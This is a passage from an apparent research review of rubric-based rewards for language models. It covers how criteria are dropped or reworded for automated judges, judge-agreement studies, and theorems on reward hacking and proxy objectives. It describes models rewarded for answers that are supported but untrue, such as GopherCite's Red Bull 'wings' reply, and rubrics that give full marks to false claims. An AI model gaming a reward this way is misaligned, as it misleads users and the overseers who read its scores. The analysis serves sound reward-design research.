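| Judge error rate | Unanimous on 5 systems | Unanimous on 10 systems | $\hat{q}$ of at least 0.80 on 10 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 21% | 57% |
| 10% | 21% | 4% | 20% |
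| 15% | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Chen and colleagues object that the formula has no term for how informative a criterion is, so useful and useless criteria with the same error rate are dropped equally fast. But error rates vary between criteria, and small differences compound. With five systems, a criterion with a 15% error rate is about five times less likely to be kept than one with a 5% error rate. With ten systems, it is more than 25 times less likely. The softer threshold keeps far more criteria, but with ten systems the difference is still about tenfold.

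On 843 of the financial criteria, the three judges were unanimous about 80% of the time when only one system's report counted, 50% with four systems and 25% with twelve. If every criterion had the same 80% chance of agreement on each report, the judges would have been unanimous on only about 7% of criteria across all twelve. The actual 25% suggests that the contentious criteria were dropped early and that the rest were easy to judge. The fall in agreement also means that adding systems to a benchmark shrinks its rubric even when nobody has changed a criterion.

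Some kinds of criteria are more likely to be dropped than others. When Luan and colleagues ran one judge three times on the same reports, its verdict changed in 10.0% of cases for criteria about insight and 6.9% for criteria about following instructions. This small difference would grow over ten reports. If the rates applied independently to each report, 35% of the insight criteria would have no changed verdicts, compared with 49% of the instruction-following criteria.

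The formula gives the same survival rate for error rates of 5% and 95%, because judges that are nearly always wrong also agree with each other. Using the majority verdict does not reliably prevent errors either. In the research-planning experiment by Goel and colleagues, the majority verdict of three judges on which plan was better overall matched the experts' majority only 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30.

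### The medical rubric after dropping

Suppose judges have a 5% error rate on the criteria for the likely cause, emergency care and dose, and a 15% error rate on those for false claims, the patient's circumstances and length. With three judges and five responses, a unanimity filter would keep 29% of the rubric's weight on average. The criteria on false claims, circumstances and length make up 47% of the full rubric's weight, but would make up only about 14% of the weight expected to remain.

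Suppose the developers delete those three criteria. Response A gives the cause, the warning and the dose, so it meets all the remaining criteria. Response B lacks the dose.

| Rubric | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8/15 = 0.53 | 13/15 = 0.87 |
| Without false claims, circumstances and length | 8/8 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The ranking reverses, and the response with a false claim in it now gets full marks.

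Suppose GRPO compares A and B with a response C, whose only fault is a false claim. Under the full rubric, the advantages are about −1.3 for A, +1.1 for B and +0.2 for C. After the deletion, they are about +0.7 for A, −1.4 for B and +0.7 for C. Training would then push the policy away from B, the best of the three responses, and would reinforce A and C equally, although A also ignores the patient's circumstances and runs too long.

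Coverage has fallen to 8/15, or 53%, but the scores don't reflect this because the reward formula divides by the remaining weight. If the developers had kept dividing by 15, no response could have scored above 0.53, which would have shown that something was missing. The divisor doesn't affect the advantages within a group, because GRPO rescales them, but it does affect how people read the reward curve. A's score of 1.00 and the judge's low error rate would both look like progress to them.

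### Choosing criteria under a budget

A judge may be able to assess a criterion but cost too much to use. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics, written with the papers' authors, contain 8,316 criteria that check whether the agent has written the right code, whether the code runs and whether the results match the paper. A cheaper version, Code-Dev, grades only the code as written. This cuts the cost of judging a submission from about 66 dollars to about 10 and avoids the need for expensive graphics processors.

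To make this saving, the short version, Code-Dev, drops the criteria closest to the purpose of the test, since replication means matching the results. Starace and colleagues say that nobody can fully establish in practice that code is correct without running it. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the short and full versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the short version's scores explain less than a quarter of the variation in the full version's. Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as less robust and suggest it only as a noisy first indication.

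Developers can also judge fewer criteria during training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) selects which criteria to judge so that the advantages stay close to those from judging all of them.

Choosing a short list of criteria is much harder without a full rubric to compare it with. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied this problem in the legal and financial checks that precede a company merger or a major contract. Language models read the documents for four held-out tasks and proposed 336 to 478 criteria for each. Senior practitioners had already written rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria for the same tasks. Together, the proposed criteria covered 87.6% of what the practitioners had asked for.

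The system then selected criteria without access to the expert rubrics. It ranked each criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, so the highest-ranked criteria were requirements that the models had proposed many times in slightly different words. For comparison, a second procedure with access to the expert rubrics repeatedly picked the criterion that covered the largest number of expert requirements not yet covered.

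| Criteria selected | Expert requirements covered, ranking by similarity | Expert requirements covered, choosing with the expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

At 60 criteria, about the length of an expert rubric, ranking by similarity recovered well under half of what was available in the pool. Near-duplicates took up places on the list while rarer requirements fell below the cutoff. A rare requirement might be noticing, as in one of the paper's examples, that a document mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million while the attached schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. A good reviewer should catch this, but a model is unlikely to propose the check many times.

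Two versions of pruning the pool with a language model removed useful but uncommon criteria and lowered F1, which combines coverage with the share of relevant criteria, by about 0.10. Discarding the 30% of criteria with the lowest similarity scores raised F1 by 0.07, so similarity was somewhat useful for removing poor criteria even though it ranked the rest badly.

Karkehabadi and colleagues used the same language model to generate the criteria and to decide which ones matched the experts', without a human check, and they covered only four tasks. The exact percentages could easily change, but matching errors would less easily explain the gap of more than 50 points, which is similar in size on all four tasks.

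### Tests before a criterion enters the rubric

Authors can also drop a criterion while writing the rubric. In Mehta and colleagues' procedure, the author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the author looks for ambiguity in the criterion's wording and revises it. The author also edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too.

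This test is better than agreement between judges because it compares the judge with a person who knows what the criterion means. It also catches judges that pass everything. But a criterion that fails the test however it is worded never enters the rubric, and it isn't counted in a survival rate like the 25.5% that Luan and colleagues report. The preference filter that Amazon's researchers tried in *PReMISE* at least starts from a written list, so a reader can count what it removed.

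### Tasks built around what code can check

In the cases so far, someone wrote or proposed a criterion before it was dropped. Developers can avoid writing such criteria at all by choosing tasks whose requirements a program can verify. The best-known benchmark of this type is IFEval, built at Google and described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using a keyword at least three times, answering in JSON or avoiding commas.

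"Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models" had good reasons to leave out criteria that a program cannot check. Human grading is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and the language models available as graders in 2023 could mislead. The paper also points out that an instruction like "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard. A short program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same verdict every time and is unaffected by flattery.

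Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are completely verifiable. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text comparison fails a response that most people would accept. To reduce such errors, they added a looser score that checks eight versions of the response, such as one without bold markers or one without the first line, and passes the response if any version complies. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under the strict score and 79.3% under the loose one. The loose score can also pass a response that should fail, because deleting a line may bring an overlong response under its word limit.

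One of the paper's example prompts asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. A program can check the repetition, but none of the method's 25 instruction types covers whether the name is funny or memorable, which is presumably what the user cared about.

Mehta and colleagues argue that IFEval was designed around its evaluation method rather than the ability it is supposed to measure. They say a model could pass by writing nonsense that obeyed the formatting rules. Surge AI has an interest in this conclusion because it produces expert-written rubrics, but the point about nonsense is correct. IFEval is still a useful test of whether models obey precise instructions, but as the only reward, it would not train a policy to make sense.

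Developers can also make a task easier to grade by changing the question. *QUBRIC* (2026) rewrites open training questions as narrower ones, partly because judges grade answers to open questions less consistently. Malaquias Junior and colleagues wanted to keep only verifiable tasks when they cut 3.2 million chats to 1,000, but their filter for requests too unclear to evaluate removed just 44 of the 1,399 chats that reached it. They removed far more because of language, country, length or difficulty.

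OpenAI's *GDPval* excludes 12 of its 220 published tasks from automated grading, for reasons that include the grader's lack of internet access, its restriction to Python, and problems with fonts and audio. Better tools and access to evidence could fix these problems without any change to the criteria. Human professionals are the main graders for *GDPval*, so the 12 tasks are missing only from the automated version.

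## How criteria are reworded to suit the judge

Instead of deleting a criterion, developers can replace it with one the judge grades more reliably. The rubric keeps its length and weights, so nothing seems to be missing, but the reward now measures what the new wording describes.

Rewording takes four forms, and edits often combine them. Clarifying specifies which of several readings the judge should use. Splitting breaks one criterion into parts that each get a verdict. Coarsening gives the judge fewer grades to choose from. Substituting replaces a quality that the judge cannot assess with an observable sign of it. The seven kinds of edit in *PReMISE*, for example, include splitting and substituting.

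A useful test of a rewording is whether a response could meet the new wording but fail the old one. If it could, training may push the policy towards such responses. The table shows this test applied to "contains no false claims", using invented rewordings. In the coarsening example, the judge had been grading false claims as absent, minor or serious.

| Form | New wording | A response that passes with a false claim |
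|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | Contradicts no current clinical guideline | Makes a false claim on a point that the guidelines do not cover |
| Splitting | Gives the right cause; gives the right dose; gives the right warning signs | Gets all three right but wrongly says the drug is safe with alcohol |
| Coarsening | Contains no serious false claims | Misstates how soon the drug takes effect |
| Substituting | Cites a source that supports each claim | Cites a study that later research contradicted |

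Better wording would only partly help. The criterion covers every claim in a response, including claims the rubric's author could not foresee, so a version that refers to particular facts or documents will usually miss some claims.

Even a judge that applies the new wording perfectly can therefore have a high false positive rate on the original criterion:

$$f = P(\text{meets the new wording} \mid \text{fails the old wording})$$

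Developers will not see this rate if they compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who also grade by the new wording. The judge and the people could agree on every verdict even if half of the responses with false claims passed.

### Clarifying what a criterion means

Sometimes a criterion's wording does not convey what its author meant. Mehta and colleagues describe a criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration", which the judge took to rule out the phrase "his heart". Both words begin with *h*, but "his" is normally unstressed, and the author meant the poetic device, which repeats stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. Once the criterion was reworded to specify this, the judge agreed with the author both on text that should pass and on text that should fail. A poem containing "his heart" meets the new wording but fails a literal reading of the old one, which the author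 never intended. The new wording therefore has to be checked against what the designers meant.

The experts who write these rubrics first read several model responses to the prompt and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. For example, a user might ask for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

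The expert then rewords the criterion until it passes the two checks described earlier. The judge must agree with the expert's verdict on a response, and it must change its verdict when an edit to the response makes the opposite verdict correct. For "contains no false claims", the edit might add a wrong maximum dose to an accurate answer.

These checks catch severe failures more reliably than moderate ones. The judge in the earlier example passes 90% of good responses and 40% of bad ones. If its two verdicts are independent, it has a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) of passing the original response and failing the edited one. If an expert tries three wordings that make no real difference, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will seem to work. Testing each criterion on several fresh responses would make such a misleading result much less likely.

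Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts with rubrics written this way. On held-out prompts, the average share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and it also improved on two outside benchmarks. They did only one training run and did not train a comparison model on rubrics that had skipped the loop, so the gain may be due more to the experts or the prompts than to the loop. All four researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data of this kind.

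### When clearer wording only makes judges agree

Developers may let a language model, rather than experts, rewrite the criteria on which judges disagree, and count higher agreement among the judges as success. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether such rewriting also brings the judges' ratings closer to people's on three datasets that people had already rated: news summaries (SummEval), medical answers (HealthBench) and chatbot conversations (USR Topical-Chat). The five judges were three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

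The rubrics contained 75 clauses, some of which Claude Opus 5.5 had produced by splitting longer guidelines. The judges graded a development set, and Han and Kim calculated how often each pair of judges disagreed on each clause. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most contested clauses for each quality, 23 in total. It saw the items that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. In a matched control, the same model rewrote 23 other clauses, chosen at random, under the same instructions. The control matters because almost any rewrite might raise agreement by adding examples or context.

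Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before the evaluation. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha and counted a change as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. They measured agreement with people using a different standard measure on each dataset, so the figures in the last column are not comparable.

| Dataset | Agreement among judges, compared with the original rubric | Agreement among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
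|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, with an interval for the gain of 0.046 to 0.092. Rewriting random clauses produced almost none of this gain, so choosing the contested ones helped. But the judges' combined scores did not move closer to the experts' ranking of the summaries (a change of −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021).

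The other two datasets gave null results. The drop on HealthBench was not significant after correcting for the nine comparisons in the table. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the editor rewrote only 5 of its 34 clauses, and these applied to 15% of the test items.

Han and Kim suggest that disagreement shows where a clause has several readings, but not which one the human raters used. An editor that picks the wrong reading will make the judges more consistent without making them more accurate. Consistent with this, the control rubric agreed with people slightly more than the targeted one did on all three datasets, although none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. The study does not rule out a small benefit from the targeted rubric. The editor also came from the same family as three of the judges, which may have helped them read its edits alike. Han and Kim recommend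 using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

Having a model rewrite criteria can also make a judge agree much less with human experts. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a Scale AI benchmark for AI research agents, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model expand expert-written criteria with qualifiers and examples. They measured agreement with human experts by macro F1, the average of scores for how accurately a judge assigns each grade. With yes-or-no verdicts, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples in the original criteria had raised it by 1 to 3 points. When Han and Kim had a model rewrite whole rubrics in one pass and told it to add no new ideas, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01. Added material may therefore do more damage than new phrasing, though the two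 studies used different models and data.

Negative phrasing can also cause judging errors. One HealthBench clause is met only if the response contains no follow-up questions for the user. Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response that consisted only of requests for information. In its explanation, the judge correctly identified this as a failure, but it then marked the clause as met.

"Contains no false claims" is a negative criterion too. Sharma and colleagues reword such criteria to describe the error, give them negative weights and leave those weights out of the divisor. In the medical rubric, "contains a false claim" would have a weight of −4, so response A would earn 4 points out of 11 and response B would earn 9. Every response scores 4 points fewer than before, so GRPO calculates the same advantages. Any response that avoids the penalty would also have met the original criterion,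 but the judge still has to recognise false claims.

### Splitting a criterion into parts

Mehta and colleagues recommend splitting criteria that are too broad to grade reliably into concrete parts, but warn against splitting them as finely as possible. They say a criterion should test "the smallest meaningful unit", since anything smaller can credit confidently wrong answers.

Suppose the correct dose in the medical example is 500 mg twice a day, and an author splits the 2-point criterion into one point for "500 mg" and one for "twice a day". A response that recommends 500 mg four times a day now earns a point even though it doubles the daily dose, while a response that sends the patient to a pharmacist earns nothing. The split passes the test at full marks, because a response that meets both parts also meets the old criterion. The danger comes from partial credit, and the author can avoid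 it by awarding the points only when both parts are right.

Other splits lose the connection between the parts. "Fits the patient's circumstances" might be split into "mentions the kidney condition" and "recommends a treatment". A response could meet both criteria and still recommend a drug that damages the kidneys.

There is little direct evidence on whether splitting criteria makes judges more reliable. Han and Kim included a version of each rubric that listed its clauses separately without rewriting them. Agreement among judges fell slightly on SummEval (from 0.577 to 0.556) and HealthBench (from 0.375 to 0.358), and barely changed on the third dataset. But the judges still gave one overall score, so this tested presenting a rubric as a list, not grading each part separately.

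To check for false claims, a developer could split the response, rather than the criterion, into individual claims and ask the judge about each one. This covers every claim, but the judge still has to determine which ones are false.

### Using fewer grades

A judge that chooses between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" has more ways to disagree with a person than one that answers yes or no. Sharma and colleagues compared the two scales on 303 reports by three commercial research agents, checking three automated judges against the verdicts of nine experts. Macro F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 on the three-grade scale. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised it to between 0.72 and 0.76, a gain of 16 to 22 points depending on the judge and the agent. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate better reports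 from worse ones.

That conclusion seems too strong. Macro F1 tends to rise when there are fewer grades to average over, even if the judge is no more perceptive. If the three grades were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would score 0.33 on the full scale and 0.50 after two grades were merged. The judges in the study did much better than guessing, so their gain may not be as artificial, but a measure that corrects for chance would have been more informative.

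Merging the middle grade downwards is at least the stricter choice, because a report that only partly satisfies a criterion now gets no credit for it. The agents' scores fell by 6 to 8 percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same. Merging the middle grade upwards would have given partly satisfactory work full credit, as in the table's example of minor false claims.

Losing intermediate grades matters more in training than in a benchmark. If every response in a group contains at least one false claim, a yes-or-no criterion fails them all, and GRPO cannot reinforce a response with one false claim over one with five. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that ratings from 0 to 10 often produced better policies than true-or-false verdicts. Coarser grading can therefore improve a judge's agreement figures while weakening the reward.

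### Checking for support instead of truth

Before developers used rubrics as rewards, they were already replacing truth with an observable sign of it, at first for human raters. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and answer questions with references, using a reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Checking whether each claim was true would have required independent research, which they considered difficult and subjective, so they instead asked raters whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge.

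Raters judged whether claims were supported rather than whether they were true, for two main reasons. Raters can judge support more accurately, especially when a claim is technical or vague, and it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, which makes raters agree more often. Even so, comparing two answers took about ten minutes, and raters agreed with one another on only 73% of their overall preferences.

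Nakano and colleagues also warned that this procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the overall evidence. They expected the problem to grow as models became more capable. In one of their examples, WebGPT answered a question about dreams and wishes by saying that a person can make a wish come true through the power of thought. It still did better overall than the original GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 75% of its answers were true.

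DeepMind's GopherCite shows more clearly how far an answer's support can differ from its truth. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had the model answer with a verbatim quotation from a web page. Raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and as supported if the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. The instructions told them not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false. The best version gave answers that were both plausible and supported on 80% of a filtered set of factual search questions.

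On TruthfulQA, Menick and colleagues tested a version that wrote 16 answers and returned the one its reward model scored highest. Raters found 59.3% of these answers both supported and plausible, but only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers (59.3% minus 22.4%) were therefore supported and plausible but untrue. As a check on truth, the criterion would have passed at least 48% of the untrue answers, which is its false positive rate. The questions were chosen to mislead, so the rate would probably be much lower on ordinary questions.

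When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters accepted the quotation as support, although their comments suggest they knew the claim was not literally true. Menick and colleagues note that if no web page says Red Bull does not make people grow wings, no quotation can support the true answer, although one can support the false answer. The criterion therefore passes some false answers and fails some true ones. They add that a reader may find one study convincing without knowing that several others failed to replicate it, and that a short quotation can hardly support a claim like "No US President was ever an AI researcher".

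In the medical rubric, rewording a criterion could change the reward. Suppose a developer replaces "contains no false claims" with "cites a source that supports each claim" and keeps the weight at 4. Response A cites a source for every claim, including its false one, and response B is accurate but cites nothing.

| Rubric | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 8/15 = 0.53 | 13/15 = 0.87 |
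| Citations in place of truth | 12/15 = 0.80 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

The ranking reverses, as it did when the developers deleted three criteria, but this time the rubric still appears to cover accuracy in full.

Rubric writers now often check facts by putting the correct answer in the criterion. If a patient's correct dose is 500 mg twice a day, "gives the correct dose" becomes "recommends 500 mg twice a day", which the judge can check without medical knowledge. Mehta and colleagues advise this so that the judge can verify a fact without recalling it, and the sodium bicarbonate rubric from Gunjal and colleagues likewise stated the expected dose. The method works well for facts the writer can anticipate. For "contains no false claims", the writer can list likely mistakes, as Sharma and colleagues do with their negatively weighted criteria, but the list will not include unexpected ones.

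Sharma and colleagues include criteria on whether references are relevant and support the claims, alongside criteria on factual errors. Used this way, a criterion on references can catch invented or irrelevant citations without replacing the check on whether claims are true. Developers can also keep the wording of a criterion and give the judge reference material or search tools.

### Criteria that change as people read outputs

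Designers may learn what they meant by the old criterion only as they grade, but the test for rewording depends on their already knowing. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns them into automated checks. Each had up to 40 minutes, and nearly all worked on the same task, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted well-known names from 100 tweets.

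Shankar and colleagues observed two kinds of change, which they call criteria drift. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. For instance, two participants had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an entity that was not. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

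An output with two proper nouns and one common noun meets the new requirement but fails the old one. The participants may have realised that their first version was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. The study does not show which. It was small and short, and nobody trained a model on the revised criteria. The change had nothing to do with what a judge could grade, so a developer who finds that a criterion has become easier cannot assume the judge was the reason.

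In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) examined the same question in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, lay users and five language models wrote criteria after reading only a prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three responses. All three groups moved towards criteria that described features already present in the responses, such as a clear layout or a step-by-step explanation. The experts and lay users, but not the language models, also added criteria for errors and omissions. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after a response had recommended it.

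Szymanski and colleagues ask whether some of this drift is overfitting, with people adjusting their standards to the few outputs they have seen. They recommend that experts write their criteria before reading any output. Mehta and colleagues have their experts read several responses first, which probably helps the experts anticipate how a judge will misread a criterion but may also tie the rubric to what current models produce. An expert could get both benefits by writing a first version from the prompt alone and revising it after reading the responses, and would still have the original wording to test the revision against.

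## When a shorter rubric still serves the full one

Removing three criteria from the medical rubric put response A ahead of response B, but some omissions do no harm. Economists studied this problem long before anyone trained language models on rubrics, because employers also reward only what they can measure. Reinforcement learning researchers have since proved theorems about when an omission is safe, although rubrics only partly meet the theorems' assumptions.

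### When scored qualities crowd out the others

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only $J < L$ of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value, and they all draw on limited resources, so raising one leaves less for the others. The robot improves its objective for as long as it can.

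The example is a content recommendation platform whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If every floor is zero and the objective is the sum of the attributes it includes, full optimisation gives the following results.

| Attributes in the objective | Final value of each | Final value of the others | Utility |
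|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | – | 20 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Theorem 1 generalises the zeros in the table. If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its floor. If well-being settled slightly above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the shared resource this freed to increase ad revenue. The objective rises with revenue and does not depend on well-being, so the new state would score higher, and the earlier state could not have been final.

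Whether this leaves the person worse off depends on the starting point. Suppose the platform begins with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. The robot optimises revenue and engagement, raising both equally and lowering the other two equally. Utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1. The proxy score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. An objective with three attributes would have ended at a utility of 17.3, above the starting 16.

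Theorem 2 gives the condition for a loss without limit, meaning that full optimisation pushes utility below any given level if the floor of at least one missing attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, compactness means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. The condition fails if attributes can be traded one for one without limit, because a robot that cut diversity by 1,000 to raise revenue by 1,000 would leave total utility unchanged. With some further technical assumptions, the condition holds when each extra unit of an attribute brings less utility than the last for the resources it uses.

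Unmet criteria earn zero points, which limits how far a rubric score can fall. A policy that always meets the three remaining medical criteria earns at least 8 of the 15 points on the full rubric. The harm to patients has no such limit, because false claims after the first don't lower the score any further.

### When a shorter objective can reverse the order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the shared resource and ask only whether a proxy could rank two policies the wrong way round. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected reward under two reward functions. The functions are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists with

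$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A tie under either function does not count as a reversal. A simplification is an unhackable proxy that turns at least one strict difference into a tie and keeps every existing tie.

In the example, a cleaning robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. The table compares the true value of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order, with the reward a proxy gives for each.

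| True values | Proxy values | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | The attic and bedroom together beat the kitchen alone |

Leaving out only the kitchen is safe, but leaving out both the kitchen and the bedroom is not. The last two rows concern weights. Paying the same for every room, just as *RubricArmor* gives every criterion equal weight, is a simplification when the rooms' true values are close and hackable when they are further apart.

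The same reasoning gives a rule for cases where the criteria that stay keep their weights and every combination of verdicts is possible. Dropping criteria is safe when the total weight dropped is no larger than the smallest gap between two different scores on the remaining criteria. In the medical rubric, only the length criterion meets this condition.

| Criteria dropped | Response A | Response B | Could some other pair of responses swap places? |
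|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8/14 = 0.57 | 12/14 = 0.86 | No |
| Patient's circumstances | 8/13 = 0.62 | 11/13 = 0.85 | Yes |
| False claims | 8/11 = 0.73 | 9/11 = 0.82 | Yes |
| False claims and length | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 | Yes |
| False claims and circumstances | 8/9 = 0.89 | 7/9 = 0.78 | Yes |

Dropping the length criterion can hide a tie but cannot reverse the order of two responses, because length is worth 1 point and unequal totals on the other criteria differ by at least 1 point. Dropping the criterion for the patient's circumstances keeps B ahead of A but reverses other pairs. For example, a response that only names the cause earns 3 points on the full rubric, and one that gives the dose and fits the patient earns 4. Without the circumstances criterion, the first response wins 3 to 2. A developer who tested the shorter rubric only on A and B would miss this reversal.

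The safe omissions in these tables are no longer safe once a policy can act at random, as a language model does when it samples its words. Suppose the proxy again leaves out the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half of the time scores 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 under both, so the proxy ranks it above the first robot even though it is worse.

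Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. For example, a policy that always writes Response A scores 0.53 on the full rubric and 1.00 on the short one. A policy that writes a perfect response 77% of the time and a worthless one otherwise scores 0.77 on both, so the full rubric ranks this mixture above A and the short rubric ranks it below. Such a mixture exists for any policy whose two scores differ, so a proxy avoids reversals only if the scores always match once they share a scale. Considering only policies that score well under the proxy does not prevent reversals.

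Non-trivial unhackable proxies usually do exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. The condition is needed because, for example, any proxy that separates two policies of unequal value must either match their true order or reverse it. A shorter rubric may therefore rank 16 finished models correctly in a benchmark, but training can move a policy through a continuous range of behaviour where reversals are unavoidable.

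### Competition for effort and the odds of a reversal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on qualities competing for resources. Some rubric criteria do compete, because a short answer has limited room for a dose, a list of warning signs and advice about a kidney condition. For other criteria, improving an answer on one also improves it on another. Deleting a false claim, for example, makes the answer shorter.

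Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the idea of competition directly to AI training. They assume that a policy divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each. If $w_i$ is the designers' weight for a quality and $r_i$ its weight in the reward, the policy behaves as if the weight were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward covers the quality}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

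$\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much behaviour follows the reward instead of the designers' actual aims. The paper proves that uncovered qualities never get more effort than in the ideal allocation, and usually get less.

The proof establishes the direction of the distortion, but its size can vary a lot. In the medical rubric, if quality grows with the square root of effort and $\lambda$ is 0.5, dropping the three criteria cuts the share of effort spent on avoiding false claims from 37% to 15%, but total quality ends only about 5% below the ideal. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the shortfall approaches 28%. Both shortfalls are relative to an ideal policy, so training on the short rubric could still improve the actual policy overall. Wang and Huang also accept that effort on one quality can improve a related quality the rubric doesn't cover, which weakens the distortion but doesn't remove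 it.

They expect coverage to shrink as agents gain tools, because the number of ways tools can fail together grows with the number of pairs. Five tools make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. That conclusion follows only if a steady share of those pairs needs separate checks.

The theorem about reversals does not assume competition, but it applies to every possible reversal, however unlikely. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. A policy with a low proxy score and a high true value hardly matters if training would never find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring small losses of true reward, or counting how many policies a proxy ranks in the wrong order.

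The same objection applies to a result in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods. It reports a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that has zero correlation with the rubric's scores. The survey concludes that better rubric design cannot overcome this. That seems too pessimistic, because the true reward in the proof can depend on the criteria and may be one that no designer would want.

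GRPO compares responses only within a group, so it would be more useful to know how often the full and short rubrics rank two responses from the same group differently. Experts or a reference panel could estimate this from a few hundred groups and repeat the check as the policy changes. They should pay most attention to the highest scores, since the survey also reports that errors among top responses are especially harmful in reinforcement learning. Response A is an example of such an error, because it gets full marks on the short rubric despite its false claim.

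### Signs of quality and parts of it

How often the shorter and full rubrics disagree depends largely on how the dropped criteria relate to the rest. If five arithmetic questions in an exam test the same ability, a pupil who answers four correctly will probably answer the fifth correctly too, so the examiner can drop one and still rank the class fairly well. A good medical answer, however, must both name the likely cause and avoid false claims, so a rubric that drops either criterion misses a separate part of what makes the answer good.

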